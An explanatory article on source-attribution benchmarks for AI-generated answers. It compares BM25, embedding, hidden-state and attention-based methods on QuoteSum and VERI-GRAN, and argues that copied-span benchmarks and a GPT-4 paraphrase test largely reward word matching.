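# Paraphrase Tests for Source-Attribution Benchmarks

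## What does a source-attribution benchmark measure, and what is grounding?

Source attribution is the task of finding which document, passage or sentence supports a given piece of generated text. Chatbots and search engines that answer questions from retrieved documents depend on it for their citations, which should lead readers who doubt a sentence to text that supports it. A source-attribution benchmark is a fixed collection of answers and documents, annotated with the correct source for each part of each answer. Researchers run competing methods on the collection and compare how often each one picks the annotated source.

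The field has no settled vocabulary. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on generating text with evidence, of which 75% refer to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, with some using more than one term. "Grounding" is used even more loosely, for two quite different relations between a text and its source.

### The task and its scores

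Take an invented case. Someone wants to know when the Skerry lighthouse opened and why its keeper left, and a search turns up three passages:

- Passage 1: The Skerry lighthouse opened in 1874 and burned whale oil until 1902.
- Passage 2: The keeper left Skerry in 1931 after a storm flooded the lamp room.
- Passage 3: A storm in 1931 flooded the harbour and sank a dozen fishing boats.

The answer reads, "The lighthouse *opened in 1874*, and its keeper left after *a storm flooded the lamp room*." The italics mark two spans that need a source. An attribution system receives the question, the marked answer, and the three passages, which form the candidate pool. It returns a passage for each span. The gold source, which is the passage the annotation counts as correct, is Passage 1 for the first span and Passage 2 for the second. Passage 3 is a distractor that shares a storm, a flood and a year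 with Passage 2 but is unrelated to the lighthouse.

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a source. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) treats the context as a list of sentences, and the system must return the subset that fully supports the answer. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) uses marked spans, as in the lighthouse case, and the system must name the paragraph each span came from. Whole documents and paragraphs are still the usual units. Schreieder and colleagues found sentence-level evidence in only 12% of the papers they reviewed.

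When the system returns exactly one passage per span, the natural score is accuracy, the fraction of spans for which it names the right passage. A system that attributes the first span to Passage 1 and the storm span to Passage 3 scores one half. Whether an accuracy is good depends on how many passages the system has to choose from. Phukan and colleagues used two datasets. QuoteSum, whose human-written answers contain phrases copied from the passages, has 3.38 passages per question on average, and Verifiability-Granular has 69.1. A random guess is therefore right fairly often on QuoteSum but almost never on Verifiability-Granular.

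Benchmarks use precision and recall when a system may return several sources for a span, or none. Precision is the share of the returned sources that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold sources that the system returned. Suppose a system returns Passage 1 for the first span and both Passages 2 and 3 for the second. Two of its three attributions are right, so precision is 2/3. It returned both gold sources, so recall is 1. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8. A system can also have high precision and low recall. Radevski and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining sentences from different articles, and measured 87.6% precision and 37.5% recall.

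Many methods rank the whole pool instead of choosing from it. The usual score for these methods is recall@k, which *Local-to-Global Sentence-Level Graph Reranking for Scientific Synthesis* (2026) defines as the number of gold passages among the first k, divided by the total number of gold passages. Recall@1 is the same as accuracy when each span has one gold passage, but it cannot exceed one half when each span has two. Comparing figures from different benchmarks therefore requires checking how many gold passages each span has.

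All of this assumes that the answer is correct. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) had models write the answer and its citations together, so they also computed recall on only the correctly answered questions to avoid mistaking a bad answer for a bad citation. One of their examples concerns the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, and another states that Kinshasa is the capital. Complete evidence includes both documents, although only the first gives the date.

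### Two meanings of grounding

"The storm span is grounded in Passage 2" can mean that Passage 2 supports the span or that Passage 2 caused the model to write it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first relation corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

A source can support a statement more or less strongly. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests: the statement appears word for word in the source, is a valid paraphrase of something in it, or follows logically from it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give the standard test for human judges in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Their running example is the statement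 that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968, so the listener has to subtract. The number 25 does appear in the source, but as the day of his birth, and a program that matched words would still give credit for it. The test doesn't measure whether a statement is true, because a statement can be fully attributable to a source that is wrong.

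A source contributes to a statement when it helps cause the model to produce that statement. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data by comparing a model with a counterfactual one trained without the source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the documents in a model's prompt. If a passage led to a statement, removing the passage should substantially change how likely the model is to produce that statement.

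Either relation can hold without the other. Suppose a model misreads Passage 1 and writes that the lighthouse closed in 1902. No passage supports this, so a corroborative method should return nothing, while a contributive method should return Passage 1, which someone tracking down the mistake would want to see. If the model had instead learned the lighthouse's history in training and would have written "opened in 1874" whatever was in the prompt, Passage 1 would support the statement without having contributed to it.

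A benchmark with gold passages usually tests corroboration, because annotators choose the gold source from the texts alone, before any method runs. Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborative attribution does not depend on the model, since the same sources would still support the same output if a different model produced it. A contributive label can depend on the model, since one model may take a sentence from Passage 1 while another produces the identical sentence from memory. In many benchmarks, the system under test did not write the answer. If a person wrote it by copying phrases from the gold passage, that passage is where the person, rather than the system, got the words.

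Buchmann and Gurevych explicitly require models to cite the relevant documents even for facts the models already know from training, so that readers can check the claims. A model that ignored its documents can therefore still get a high score. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), the four larger Qwen and Llama models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the passages.

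### The methods

Six families of methods recur in this literature. Word-based retrieval scores each passage by the words it shares with the span, and BM25 is the standard formula. Embedding retrieval, or dense retrieval, uses a trained encoder to turn the span and each passage into vectors, then picks the passage whose vector is closest in direction to the span's. In principle, two texts can match this way without sharing any words. A reranker takes the span and one passage together as input and outputs a relevance score. This takes more computation per pair, so people mostly run rerankers on a short list from a faster method.

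Entailment models predict whether a passage implies a statement, which roughly automates the "According to P" test. Prompted language models receive the passages and the answer in one prompt, with an instruction to name the source. The last family of methods uses a model's internal states. Phukan and colleagues run the documents, question and answer through a language model and collect its hidden states, the vectors that represent each token at a given layer. They average the vectors over the answer span and look for the document span whose average vector is most similar. Other methods in this family use attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

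The more elaborate families of methods do not always score higher than the simpler ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 1,375 questions about research papers, where random choice gets a recall@1 of 0.03. BM25 reached 0.69, while a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had tuned to judge support reached 0.58. Four prompted language models ranged from 0.51 to 0.76.

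### BM25 by hand

BM25 treats a text as a bag of words, so word order plays no part. Several variants exist. The one below is the default in Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, who took it from the search library Lucene. For a span S and a passage D:

score(S, D) = sum over the words t in S of IDF(t) × TF(t, D) / (TF(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

TF(t, D) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage D, |D| is the length of the passage, and L is the average passage length in the pool. N is the number of passages in the pool, and n(t) is the number that contain the word. The inverse document frequency (IDF) factor gives rare words more weight. The fraction after it rises with repetition but never reaches 1, which limits how much repeating a single word can raise a passage's score. k₁ sets how quickly the fraction levels off, and b sets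 how heavily the formula penalises long passages. Common settings are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

In the lighthouse example, drop the function words (the, a, in, and, after, until) and each passage has eight words left. The lengths are equal, so the length term is 1. No word occurs twice in a passage, so every match contributes its IDF times 1 / (1 + 1.2), or 0.4545. A word found in one passage of the three has an IDF of ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.981, and a word found in two has ln(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.470. (The function word "the", which is in all three, would have had only 0.134.)

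Four words in the storm span are left to match: storm, flooded, lamp and room. Passage 2 contains all four and scores 0.4545 × (0.470 + 0.470 + 0.981 + 0.981) = 1.32. Passage 3 contains only "storm" and "flooded" and scores 0.43, and Passage 1 scores zero. BM25 ranks the gold source first by a wide margin, all of which comes from "lamp" and "room".

Implementations differ in how they prepare the words. Many apply stemming, which cuts "flooded" and "flooding" to a common root. The effect is modest on average. Across fifteen retrieval datasets, Lù found that stemming and removing function words together raised the mean score from 38.3 to 39.7 on a 100-point ranking measure.

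### Shared words as evidence

Researchers often measure how much two texts overlap using token-Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It runs from 0 to 1. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching scientific literature, uses it as a diagnostic, computing it after lowercasing, removing function words and stemming. In all 24 comparisons, the candidates returned by an embedding retriever shared fewer words with the query after fine-tuning than before.

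The storm span has four content words, all of them among the eight in Passage 2, so the overlap is 4/8 = 0.50. A verbatim copy scores below 1 because the passage contains other words too, and the score can be tiny if the passage is long. Rewording the span as "a storm drove seawater into the lantern chamber" gives it five content words, of which only "storm" is in the passage, so the overlap drops to 1/12, or 0.08.

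| Span | Overlap with gold passage | BM25, Passage 1 | BM25, Passage 2 | BM25, Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened in 1874 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| a storm flooded the lamp room | 0.50 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| a storm drove seawater into the lantern chamber | 0.08 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Matching words is a reasonable way to find a source. If an answer contains "1874" and only one passage in the pool does, that passage is very probably the source, and a careful human would start there too. Phukan and colleagues built their method on the observation that language models' answers often consist of text copied verbatim from the documents and joined by the model's own "glue text". When the answer appears word for word in its source, BM25 can do about as well as any other method. On one such dataset, Buchmann and Gurevych used the question and the correct answer together as the query, and BM25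 found the evidence 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for an embedding retriever.

The concern applies to methods that rely only on shared words. When Buchmann and Gurevych tested yes-or-no questions, the answers supplied no useful words, so BM25 had only the question to match. Its score fell to 68.3%, while the embedding retriever found the evidence every time. The last row of the table shows the same problem on a small scale. The reworded span still describes the flooded lamp room, and most readers would readily attribute it to Passage 2, but BM25 can match only the word "storm", so Passages 2 and 3 tie. On the copied span, BM25 and a method that could follow the rewording would both have chosen Passage 2 and scored the same.

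## Why can a benchmark built from copied text be solved by matching words?

Every word of a copied span appears in the passage it came from, so a word matcher can always find matches in a benchmark made only of copied spans. QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular (VERI-GRAN) are both benchmarks of this kind. People copied the spans in QuoteSum, while software selected those in VERI-GRAN because they matched.

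### Two datasets of copied spans

Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *SEMQA*, built QuoteSum to study answers in which every factual phrase is a quotation. They wanted language models to write this way because a reader can check a quotation quickly. Other researchers later used the dataset to test attribution methods. It has 4,009 such answers to 1,376 questions, of which a model generated 984 from Wikipedia and people wrote 392. Every question has more than one answer. A typical question is "Who plays as beast in beauty and the beast?", since the actor depends on the version.

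The writers were native English speakers with degrees in journalism or a related field. Each saw a question with Wikipedia passages, usually two or three and never more than seven. They were told to copy informative spans whenever possible and to type new words only to connect them. When a writer selected a phrase in a passage and copied it into the answer box, the software recorded which passage it came from. That record is the gold label. Nobody decided afterwards which passage supports a span, so the words of every labeled span are in its gold passage.

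The choice of passages also helps a word matcher. Schuster and colleagues wanted several different answers to each question. For the generated questions, they dropped a passage if its short answer already appeared in an earlier one. For the human-written questions, they removed passages that shared more than 40% of their words with another. As a side effect, a copied phrase is more likely to occur in only one of the passages.

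Matching words doesn't always solve such a benchmark, because a short copied span can occur in several passages. Phukan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt containing a worked example about the Bond girl in the film *You Only Live Twice*, with five passages. One marked span in the answer is a whole clause about the character Kissy Suzuki, which is easy to place. The other spans are "Aki", "the", "Bond" and the title of the film. "Aki" occurs in at least three of the passages, and "the" could have come from almost anywhere, but the only correct passage for each span is the one the writer happened to copy it from.

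VERI-GRAN started from machine-written answers with citations to web pages, which Nelson Liu and colleagues had collected from four commercial search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan (2024) report in *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* that people judged whether the cited page supported each sentence of an answer. If the page fully supported a sentence, they also marked the sentences on the page that provided the support.

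Phukan and colleagues turned this into a benchmark for spans. They split the web pages into sentences and kept only the statements supported by a single sentence. They compared each statement with its supporting sentence character by character, and marked each token of the statement whose characters all matched. They then removed spans containing only punctuation and function words. The test set has 197 statements with 320 marked spans.

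So although a person chose the gold sentence for its meaning, a program chose the span by matching its wording. Suppose a search engine had reworded Passage 2 of the lighthouse example as "a storm drove seawater into the lantern chamber". The procedure would mark "a storm", discard "the", and leave "seawater" and "lantern chamber" unmarked. A system would then be scored on finding the source of "a storm", but not of the reworded part, where BM25 has nothing to match.

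Most of the search engines' wording was copied. In a separate task, Phukan and colleagues tested whether methods could tell copied tokens from the model's own. On VERI-GRAN, the best strategy was to mark every token as copied, which gave a precision of 0.73, so roughly three quarters of the tokens were copies. Sancheti and colleagues used the same search-engine answers without character matching and left out answer sentences that came directly from the documents. When each method returned one source sentence per answer sentence, BM25 had a precision of 0.67, compared with 0.66 for the embedding retriever GTR and 0.70 for the reranker MonoT5. Sancheti's team took the good results of simple retrieval as a sign that the answers in existing datasets stay too close to their sources.

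### The hidden-state method

Phukan and colleagues suspected that a model that copies from a document must carry some trace of where the words came from, and that the trace is in its hidden states. Their method has five steps:

1. Join the documents, the question and the answer into one prompt and run it through a language model once. At a chosen layer, record the vector hᵢ of every token.
2. Average the vectors of the n tokens in the span: h_S = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n.
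3. Compute the cosine similarity between h_S and the vector of each document token, where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|). Keep the most similar document tokens as "anchors".
4. Around each anchor, take windows of neighbouring tokens up to a maximum length. Average the vectors in each window and compute the similarity of that average to h_S.
5. Return the window with the highest similarity. If the documents come divided into passages, give each passage the score of its best window and return the top passage.

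The method needs no training, and only the layer was tuned for this task. The model that does the forward pass can differ from the one that wrote the answer, and it always did on these two benchmarks.

### The 2024 scores

The scores below are accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.72 | 68.20 |
| GTR (embedding retriever) | 72.57 | 53.15 |
| MonoT5 (reranker) | 89.24 | 67.43 |
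| GPT-3.5, prompted | 90.18 | 26.40 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 90.59 | 62.11 |
| Hidden states, Llama-7b | 87.51 | 77.33 |
| Hidden states, Mistral-7b | 89.95 | 77.71 |
| Hidden states, Yi-6b | 89.24 | 77.61 |
| Hidden states, OPT-350m | 75.29 | – |
| Humans | – | 92.04 |

The human figure is the average of four people who work in language processing. The GPT figures are out of date. Phukan and colleagues attribute the collapse on VERI-GRAN to its long prompts, in which models of that time often failed to find information. The result is a poor guide to what a prompted model could do now.

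A random guess would be right about a third of the time on QuoteSum, which averages 3.38 candidates per question, and 1.4% of the time on VERI-GRAN, which averages 69.1. (Phukan and colleagues call the candidates in both datasets passages, but Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) make clear in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* that those in VERI-GRAN are single sentences.) On both datasets, BM25 closes roughly two thirds of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

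From this table alone, the claim that matching words solves these benchmarks looks overstated, though BM25 does well for a formula that ignores word order. On QuoteSum, it gets one span in four wrong and trails GPT-4 by 15 points. On VERI-GRAN, it beats GPT-4, GTR and (barely) MonoT5, but not the hidden-state method.

BM25 is a crude way of matching words, though, because it ignores their order. Suppose a writer copies "storm in 1931" from Passage 3 of the lighthouse example, which begins "A storm in 1931 flooded the harbour". Passage 2 also contains "storm" and "1931", but in the phrase "in 1931 after a storm". BM25 gives both passages 0.4545 × (0.470 + 0.470) = 0.43, a tie. A search for the exact phrase would find only Passage 3. A program can therefore match words much better than BM25 does without understanding them.

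### Layer 0 and the repeated strings

The hidden-state method becomes such a program if it uses layer 0, the vectors that enter the model before any processing. In Llama, Mistral and Yi, a token's layer-0 vector depends only on which token it is, so "storm" has the same vector in every sentence. If a window in the gold passage has exactly the same tokens as the span, the average vectors of the window and the span are identical, and their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value.

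We can see how this differs from BM25 if we assume, for simplicity, that the vectors of different tokens are perpendicular and of equal length. For "storm in 1931", the matching window in Passage 3 has a similarity of 1. The best window in Passage 2 is "in 1931", which has two of the three tokens and a similarity of 2/√6, or 0.82. The longer window "in 1931 after a storm" has all three, but the extra words lower its similarity to 0.77. Layer 0 breaks the tie because it gives a higher score when the matching words are close together. It has no information about what the words mean or about the sentence around them.

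Phukan and colleagues compared all the layers on the QuoteSum training set. In every larger model, layer 0, which only looks up token identities, had the highest accuracy. They attribute this to the many spans that an exact match identifies unambiguously. Because layer 0 favours exact matches, they excluded it for the larger models when choosing layers for the test scores in the table. The figures of 88% to 90% on QuoteSum therefore come from layers that were less accurate than layer 0 on the training set. If the training and test questions are alike, pure token matching would have scored about as well as GPT-4.

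The smallest model, OPT-350m, provides a check. Its layer-0 vectors also depend on token position, so copies of a word at different positions have different vectors. Its accuracy starts low and improves towards the middle and final layers, as expected if the advantage of layer 0 in the other models comes from exact matching.

An exact match doesn't identify the source when the same string occurs in several passages. Phukan and colleagues collected the QuoteSum test items where this happens and compared each layer's accuracy with that of choosing an occurrence at random. The early layers did worse than random. Accuracy then improved, peaking in the middle layers for Mistral-7b and Llama-70b and in later layers for Llama-7b and OPT-350m.

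The lighthouse passages show why depth would matter. "Skerry" is in both Passage 1 ("The Skerry lighthouse opened") and Passage 2 ("The keeper left Skerry"). If an answer reads "The keeper had to abandon *Skerry*", layer 0 gives both passages a similarity of 1. At a deeper layer, the vector for "Skerry" also reflects the words before it, so the occurrence in Passage 2 should be closer. It is less clear why the early layers scored below chance rather than at chance. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always taking the first occurrence, could have that effect. Context may also explain why all the models were more accurate for spans late in the answer, where the model has already read more of the text.

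QuoteSum therefore mixes two tasks, finding a string and choosing between copies of it. The overall accuracy depends mostly on how common each task is. Suppose that a fraction r of the spans occur in two passages and the rest in one, and that a string matcher always finds the unique spans and guesses between the two passages for the others. Its expected accuracy is 1 − r/2. If r were 20%, an invented figure, the matcher would score 90%, and a method that used context perfectly could beat it by only 10 points.

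QuoteSum can largely be solved by finding the same tokens side by side, but not by running BM25. The evidence for VERI-GRAN is thinner. Phukan and colleagues compared layers only on QuoteSum, and their best method still scored 14 points below human readers on VERI-GRAN. Hidden states beat BM25 on VERI-GRAN, but that could be because they capture context or simply because they match whole phrases.

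### An earlier case: tracing facts to training data

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) had met a similar problem two years earlier in a contributive task, finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, they fine-tuned a language model on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, then queried it with template sentences about the same facts. The gold sources were the training sentences that express the queried fact.

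They tested two kinds of method that look inside the model. The gradient method estimates how far a training step on one example would have improved the model's prediction on the query. The embedding method compares hidden states, much as Phukan and colleagues did later. The score was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank for the first correct example in each method's list, here multiplied by 100. BM25, which had no access to the model, scored 77.55, while the best of the other methods, a combination of gradients and embeddings, scored 67.66.

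The comparison favoured the methods that BM25 beat. Scoring every training example with the gradient method would have taken too much computation, so Akyürek and colleagues had each method rank a short list containing all the correct examples, the 100 that BM25 ranked highest, and 200 others. Leaving out wrong candidates can raise a method's score but not lower it. BM25's score is the same as it would be on the full set, because the list included its strongest wrong candidates.

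Akyürek and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the result. The queries and the training sentences shared wording, which helps BM25. The model may also have known many of the facts before fine-tuning, in which case the sentences taught it little and left nothing to detect. They therefore built a second dataset of invented facts about numbered entities. They gave each entity four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and varied the wording of the relations. On this dataset, the gradient method scored 100, embeddings 99.58 and BM25 87.69.

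BM25 scored 10 points higher on the invented facts than on the real ones, so the reversal doesn't show that it fails once the shared words are gone. The order changed because the other methods improved even more. The new dataset removed both obstacles at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal is due to the wording.

The embedding method again worked best at the first layer, the output of the embedding layer, and Akyürek and colleagues inferred that much of its success came from similarity between words. Gradients also worked best at the embedding layer, but the same explanation doesn't apply to them, because a gradient at that layer has passed back through the whole network and so also reflects context.

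### Later scores

The best published results on both datasets are now well above those of 2024. Ding and colleagues replaced hidden states with attention weights from a middle layer. For each token in the span, they kept the two document tokens that received the most attention, then added up the weights for each passage. With the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Llama2, this method scored 79.4% and 81.3% on QuoteSum, not far above BM25.

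The large gain came from widening the span. Ding and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that a company earned "one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively". The model reads from left to right, so at the word "one" it hasn't yet reached the year, and the wrong document may fit just as well. They used a grammatical parser to find the verb that governs the span and the words that belong with it, and added the evidence for those words. In this example, the added words are the company, "earned" and the right year. Accuracy on QuoteSum rose to 93.3% and 94.0%. On VERI-GRAN it rose from 70.9% to 84.6% with Qwen2 and from 66.7% to 78.2% with Llama2.

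Most of the improvement on QuoteSum doesn't require the parser. Ding and colleagues got 92.5% and 93.2% by using the whole sentence around the span. This fits the account of the repeated strings, in which a short span is ambiguous and the surrounding text resolves the ambiguity. But in these datasets the surrounding text is often copied too. A BM25 query made from the whole sentence would have more copied words to match and would probably improve as well, so a task that requires context doesn't necessarily require understanding what the text means.

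*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached 91.3% to 92.5% on QuoteSum with three models and 82.2% to 84.8% on VERI-GRAN, although its method can give credit only for exact matches. Its top score on VERI-GRAN is level with the best from Ding and colleagues.

It works on one answer token at a time. It compares the text before that token with the text before each document token, and predicts the document token whose preceding text is most similar. The prediction succeeds if that token is identical to the answer token. Each document token's credit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the prediction's success (from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, or none) when the token is added to each subset of the other document tokens, with each subset size given equal weight.

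Suppose there are two document tokens, A, which is identical to the answer token, and B, which is different. If A has the closer lead-in, the prediction succeeds whenever A is present, so A gets a credit of 1 and B gets 0. If B has the closer lead-in, the prediction succeeds only when A is alone. Adding A to the empty set then changes the outcome from 0 to 1, and adding A to B changes nothing, so A gets the average, 1/2. By the same reasoning, B gets −1/2. A token that differs from the answer token can never get positive credit, however well its context fits, so "lamp" in a passage could not count in favour of "lantern" in an answer.

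One of the best scores on VERI-GRAN belongs to a method that finds exact matches and uses context to choose between them, which is strong evidence that the benchmark rewards matching words. Subtler measures of similarity can do worse than exact matching when the text is purely copied. Xiao and colleagues ran a test in which the context was a list of random keys and values, and noted that a naive exact match would get every item right. Their own method also got every item right, while hidden states scored 91% with one model and 73% with another, and an off-the-shelf embedding model scored 58%.

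Scores from different papers are only loosely comparable. Both teams re-ran the hidden-state method and got lower scores than the original ones. Xiao and colleagues measured 75.6% on QuoteSum with a Yi model, compared with the 89.2% Phukan and colleagues had reported. Ding and colleagues measured 67.1% and 64.5% on VERI-GRAN, both below BM25's 68.2%. The models, layers and window lengths were not all the same, so the re-runs don't refute the original scores. But they make the lead of hidden states over BM25 on VERI-GRAN less certain than it appeared in the 2024 table.

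None of this means that every method with a high score is just matching words. Ding and colleagues also translated the answers into Chinese, segment by segment, and left the passages in English. That removes nearly all the shared words, apart from things like numerals and untranslated names. The results with Qwen2 were:

| Method | QuoteSum, original | QuoteSum, Chinese answers | VERI-GRAN, original | VERI-GRAN, Chinese answers |
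|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 80.4 | 76.1 | 67.1 | 61.6 |
| Attention weights | 79.4 | 76.0 | 70.9 | 65.3 |
| Attention weights with parser | 93.3 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 72.5 |

The losses are 3 to 6 points on QuoteSum and 6 to 12 on VERI-GRAN, and some of that may come from the difficulty of working across languages or from translation errors. BM25 was not tested, but there would have been almost no shared words for it to match. The methods that use a model's internal states evidently can find a source without shared words. The original QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN scores could not have shown this, because a method without that ability does about as well on copied spans. Phukan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested mainly verbatim spans, and they made a first attempt to remove the copying within English by having GPT-4 paraphrase the QuoteSum answers.

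## What happened when the QuoteSum answers were paraphrased?

A paraphrase test re-runs a benchmark after rewording its text, keeping the meaning and the gold sources the same. Phukan and colleagues report one in a short appendix. They had GPT-4 reword the copied spans in the QuoteSum test answers, then tested seven methods again. All seven lost a little accuracy. BM25, which only matches words, still chose the right passage for 74% of the spans, so the rewording must have left many useful words in place, probably because of the instruction given to GPT-4.

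### The rewriting rule

GPT-4 received the passages, the question and the answer, with the copied spans in square brackets. It was instructed to paraphrase the bracketed text but keep any entities intact, and to return the answer in its original format. An entity is a specific named thing, such as a person, a place or a film. The prompt doesn't define the term, so it was left to GPT-4 whether a date, for instance, counted as an entity.

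The rule that entities stay unchanged makes sense, because replacing "Skerry" with "the island" might make it unclear which passage supports the span. But names and dates are also the words most likely to identify a single passage. Because of how Schuster and colleagues chose the passages, the name that answers a QuoteSum question will often occur in only one of them, and the rule keeps that name in the answer.

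The lighthouse passages can illustrate what survives paraphrasing. This example assumes that an answer copied the four spans below and that GPT-4 counted dates as entities. The rewordings are invented, and they apply the rule as fully as possible by replacing every content word that is not part of an entity.

| Copied span | Reworded span | Content words kept | BM25's choice before | BM25's choice after |
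|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened in 1874 | began operating in 1874 | 1874 | Passage 1 | Passage 1 |
| the keeper left Skerry in 1931 | the warden departed from Skerry in 1931 | Skerry, 1931 | Passage 2 | Passage 2 |
| a storm flooded the lamp room | a gale swamped the lantern chamber | none | Passage 2 | no match |
| Skerry | Skerry | Skerry | tie between 1 and 2 | tie between 1 and 2 |

In the second row, the rewording removes half of the span's matching words. The token-Jaccard overlap with Passage 2 drops from 0.50 to 0.20, and the BM25 score drops from 1.32 to 0.43. Passage 2 still ranks first by a clear margin. Passage 1 contains "Skerry" and Passage 3 contains "1931", but neither contains both, so each scores only 0.21. BM25 fails on only one of the four spans, the one without an entity.

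A span that contains only a name doesn't change. In the answer about the Bond girl in *You Only Live Twice*, the spans "Aki", "Bond" and the film's title would all stay the same, as would "the". GPT-4 could reword only the clause about Kissy Suzuki, and it would have to keep her name.

Spans like these may be common, because QuoteSum's spans are short. According to Ding and colleagues, the average test answer has 4.6 marked spans in 275 characters, so a span and its share of the connecting text average about 60 characters, or roughly ten words. For a question such as "Who plays as beast in beauty and the beast?", the most important span is an actor's name.

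GPT-4 may also have changed the answers less than the invented examples do. It had access to the passages, and the prompt did not require it to avoid their words or specify how much to change. For example, "The lamp room flooded in a storm" is a fair paraphrase of "a storm flooded the lamp room", but it has the same four content words. BM25 ignores word order, so its score for Passage 2 would still be 1.32.

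### The scores before and after

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the smallest drops first.

| Method | Original | Paraphrased | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR (embedding retriever) | 72.57 | 71.79 | 0.78 |
| MonoT5 (reranker) | 89.24 | 88.46 | 0.78 |
| BM25 | 75.72 | 73.99 | 1.73 |
| Hidden states, Llama-7b | 87.51 | 85.74 | 1.77 |
| Hidden states, Yi-6b | 89.24 | 86.99 | 2.25 |
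| Hidden states, Mistral-7b | 89.95 | 87.06 | 2.89 |
| Hidden states, OPT-350m | 75.29 | 71.18 | 4.11 |

Phukan and colleagues took this to mean that every method lost nearly the same amount, 1–3%. They concluded that the paraphrased set is harder than the original but probably "not difficult enough to offer additional insights".

BM25's score fell by only 1.73 points, which supports the second part of that reading. If the paraphrases had removed all the shared words, BM25 would have picked sources at random and been right about a third of the time, a drop of some 40 points.

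The first part fits the table less well. Six of the seven drops round to between 1 and 3 points, but OPT-350m lost 4.11 points, more than five times as much as GTR or MonoT5. As a share of each method's original score, the drops vary just as widely, from 0.9% for MonoT5 to 5.5% for OPT-350m.

Paraphrasing also changed the order of the methods. Mistral-7b had the highest original score of the seven, 0.71 points above MonoT5, but fell 1.40 points behind MonoT5 on the paraphrased answers. OPT-350m went from 2.72 points ahead of GTR to 0.61 behind. In both cases, a trained retrieval model overtook a method that uses hidden states. The appendix gives no error bars, so it is unclear how firm these leads are.

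GTR and MonoT5 lost the least, as expected, since developers train such models to match texts that express similar things in different words. Surprisingly, BM25 lost less than all four hidden-state models. It lost only 0.04 points less than Llama-7b, or two or three spans out of about 6,000, so those two losses are effectively equal. The other three hidden-state models lost between 0.5 and 2.4 points more than BM25.

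One would expect the opposite if hidden states represent meaning and BM25 matches only words. A possible explanation is that the hidden-state method also relied partly on matching tokens, as the high accuracy of layer 0 on copied text suggests. Although Phukan and colleagues excluded that layer for the larger models, they chose among the remaining ones using copied text, and they don't say whether they chose again for the paraphrases, where a different layer might work best.

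The hidden-state method may also lose accuracy on spans that GPT-4 did not change, because a span's hidden state depends on the words before it in the answer. If GPT-4 rewords an earlier span, the vector for "Skerry" changes even though the name does not. A BM25 query made of the name alone would return the same results as before. The hidden-state method's larger drop therefore need not mean that it is worse at recognising a paraphrase. Separate scores for the changed and unchanged spans would help settle this, but the appendix has only overall accuracies.

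Phukan and colleagues are more hopeful when they discuss the limits of their work, where they cite the same experiment as an indication that their method "could potentially work with paraphrased information". The experiment supports this only weakly. The three larger models kept an accuracy of 86% to 87%, but BM25, which can't match synonyms, kept 98% of its original score, so a method can do well on this set without following a paraphrase.

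Ding and colleagues' Chinese translations are better evidence for the hopeful view, because translation removes nearly all the shared words. With Qwen2, the hidden-state method lost 4.3 points on QuoteSum, hardly more than it lost with OPT-350m on English paraphrases that kept every name. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and implementations. Still, the size of the method's drop does not seem to reliably indicate how much the wording has changed.

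### What the appendix leaves out

The most serious gap is that Phukan and colleagues don't report how much of the text GPT-4 changed. They print one sample answer, but not the share of spans altered or the lexical overlap that remained. BM25's drop of 1.73 points could mean that GPT-4 changed 10% of the spans and BM25 lost about 17 points on those, or that GPT-4 changed 90% and BM25 lost about 2 points on them. Rewording does serious damage to BM25 wherever it occurs in the first case, but hardly matters in the second.

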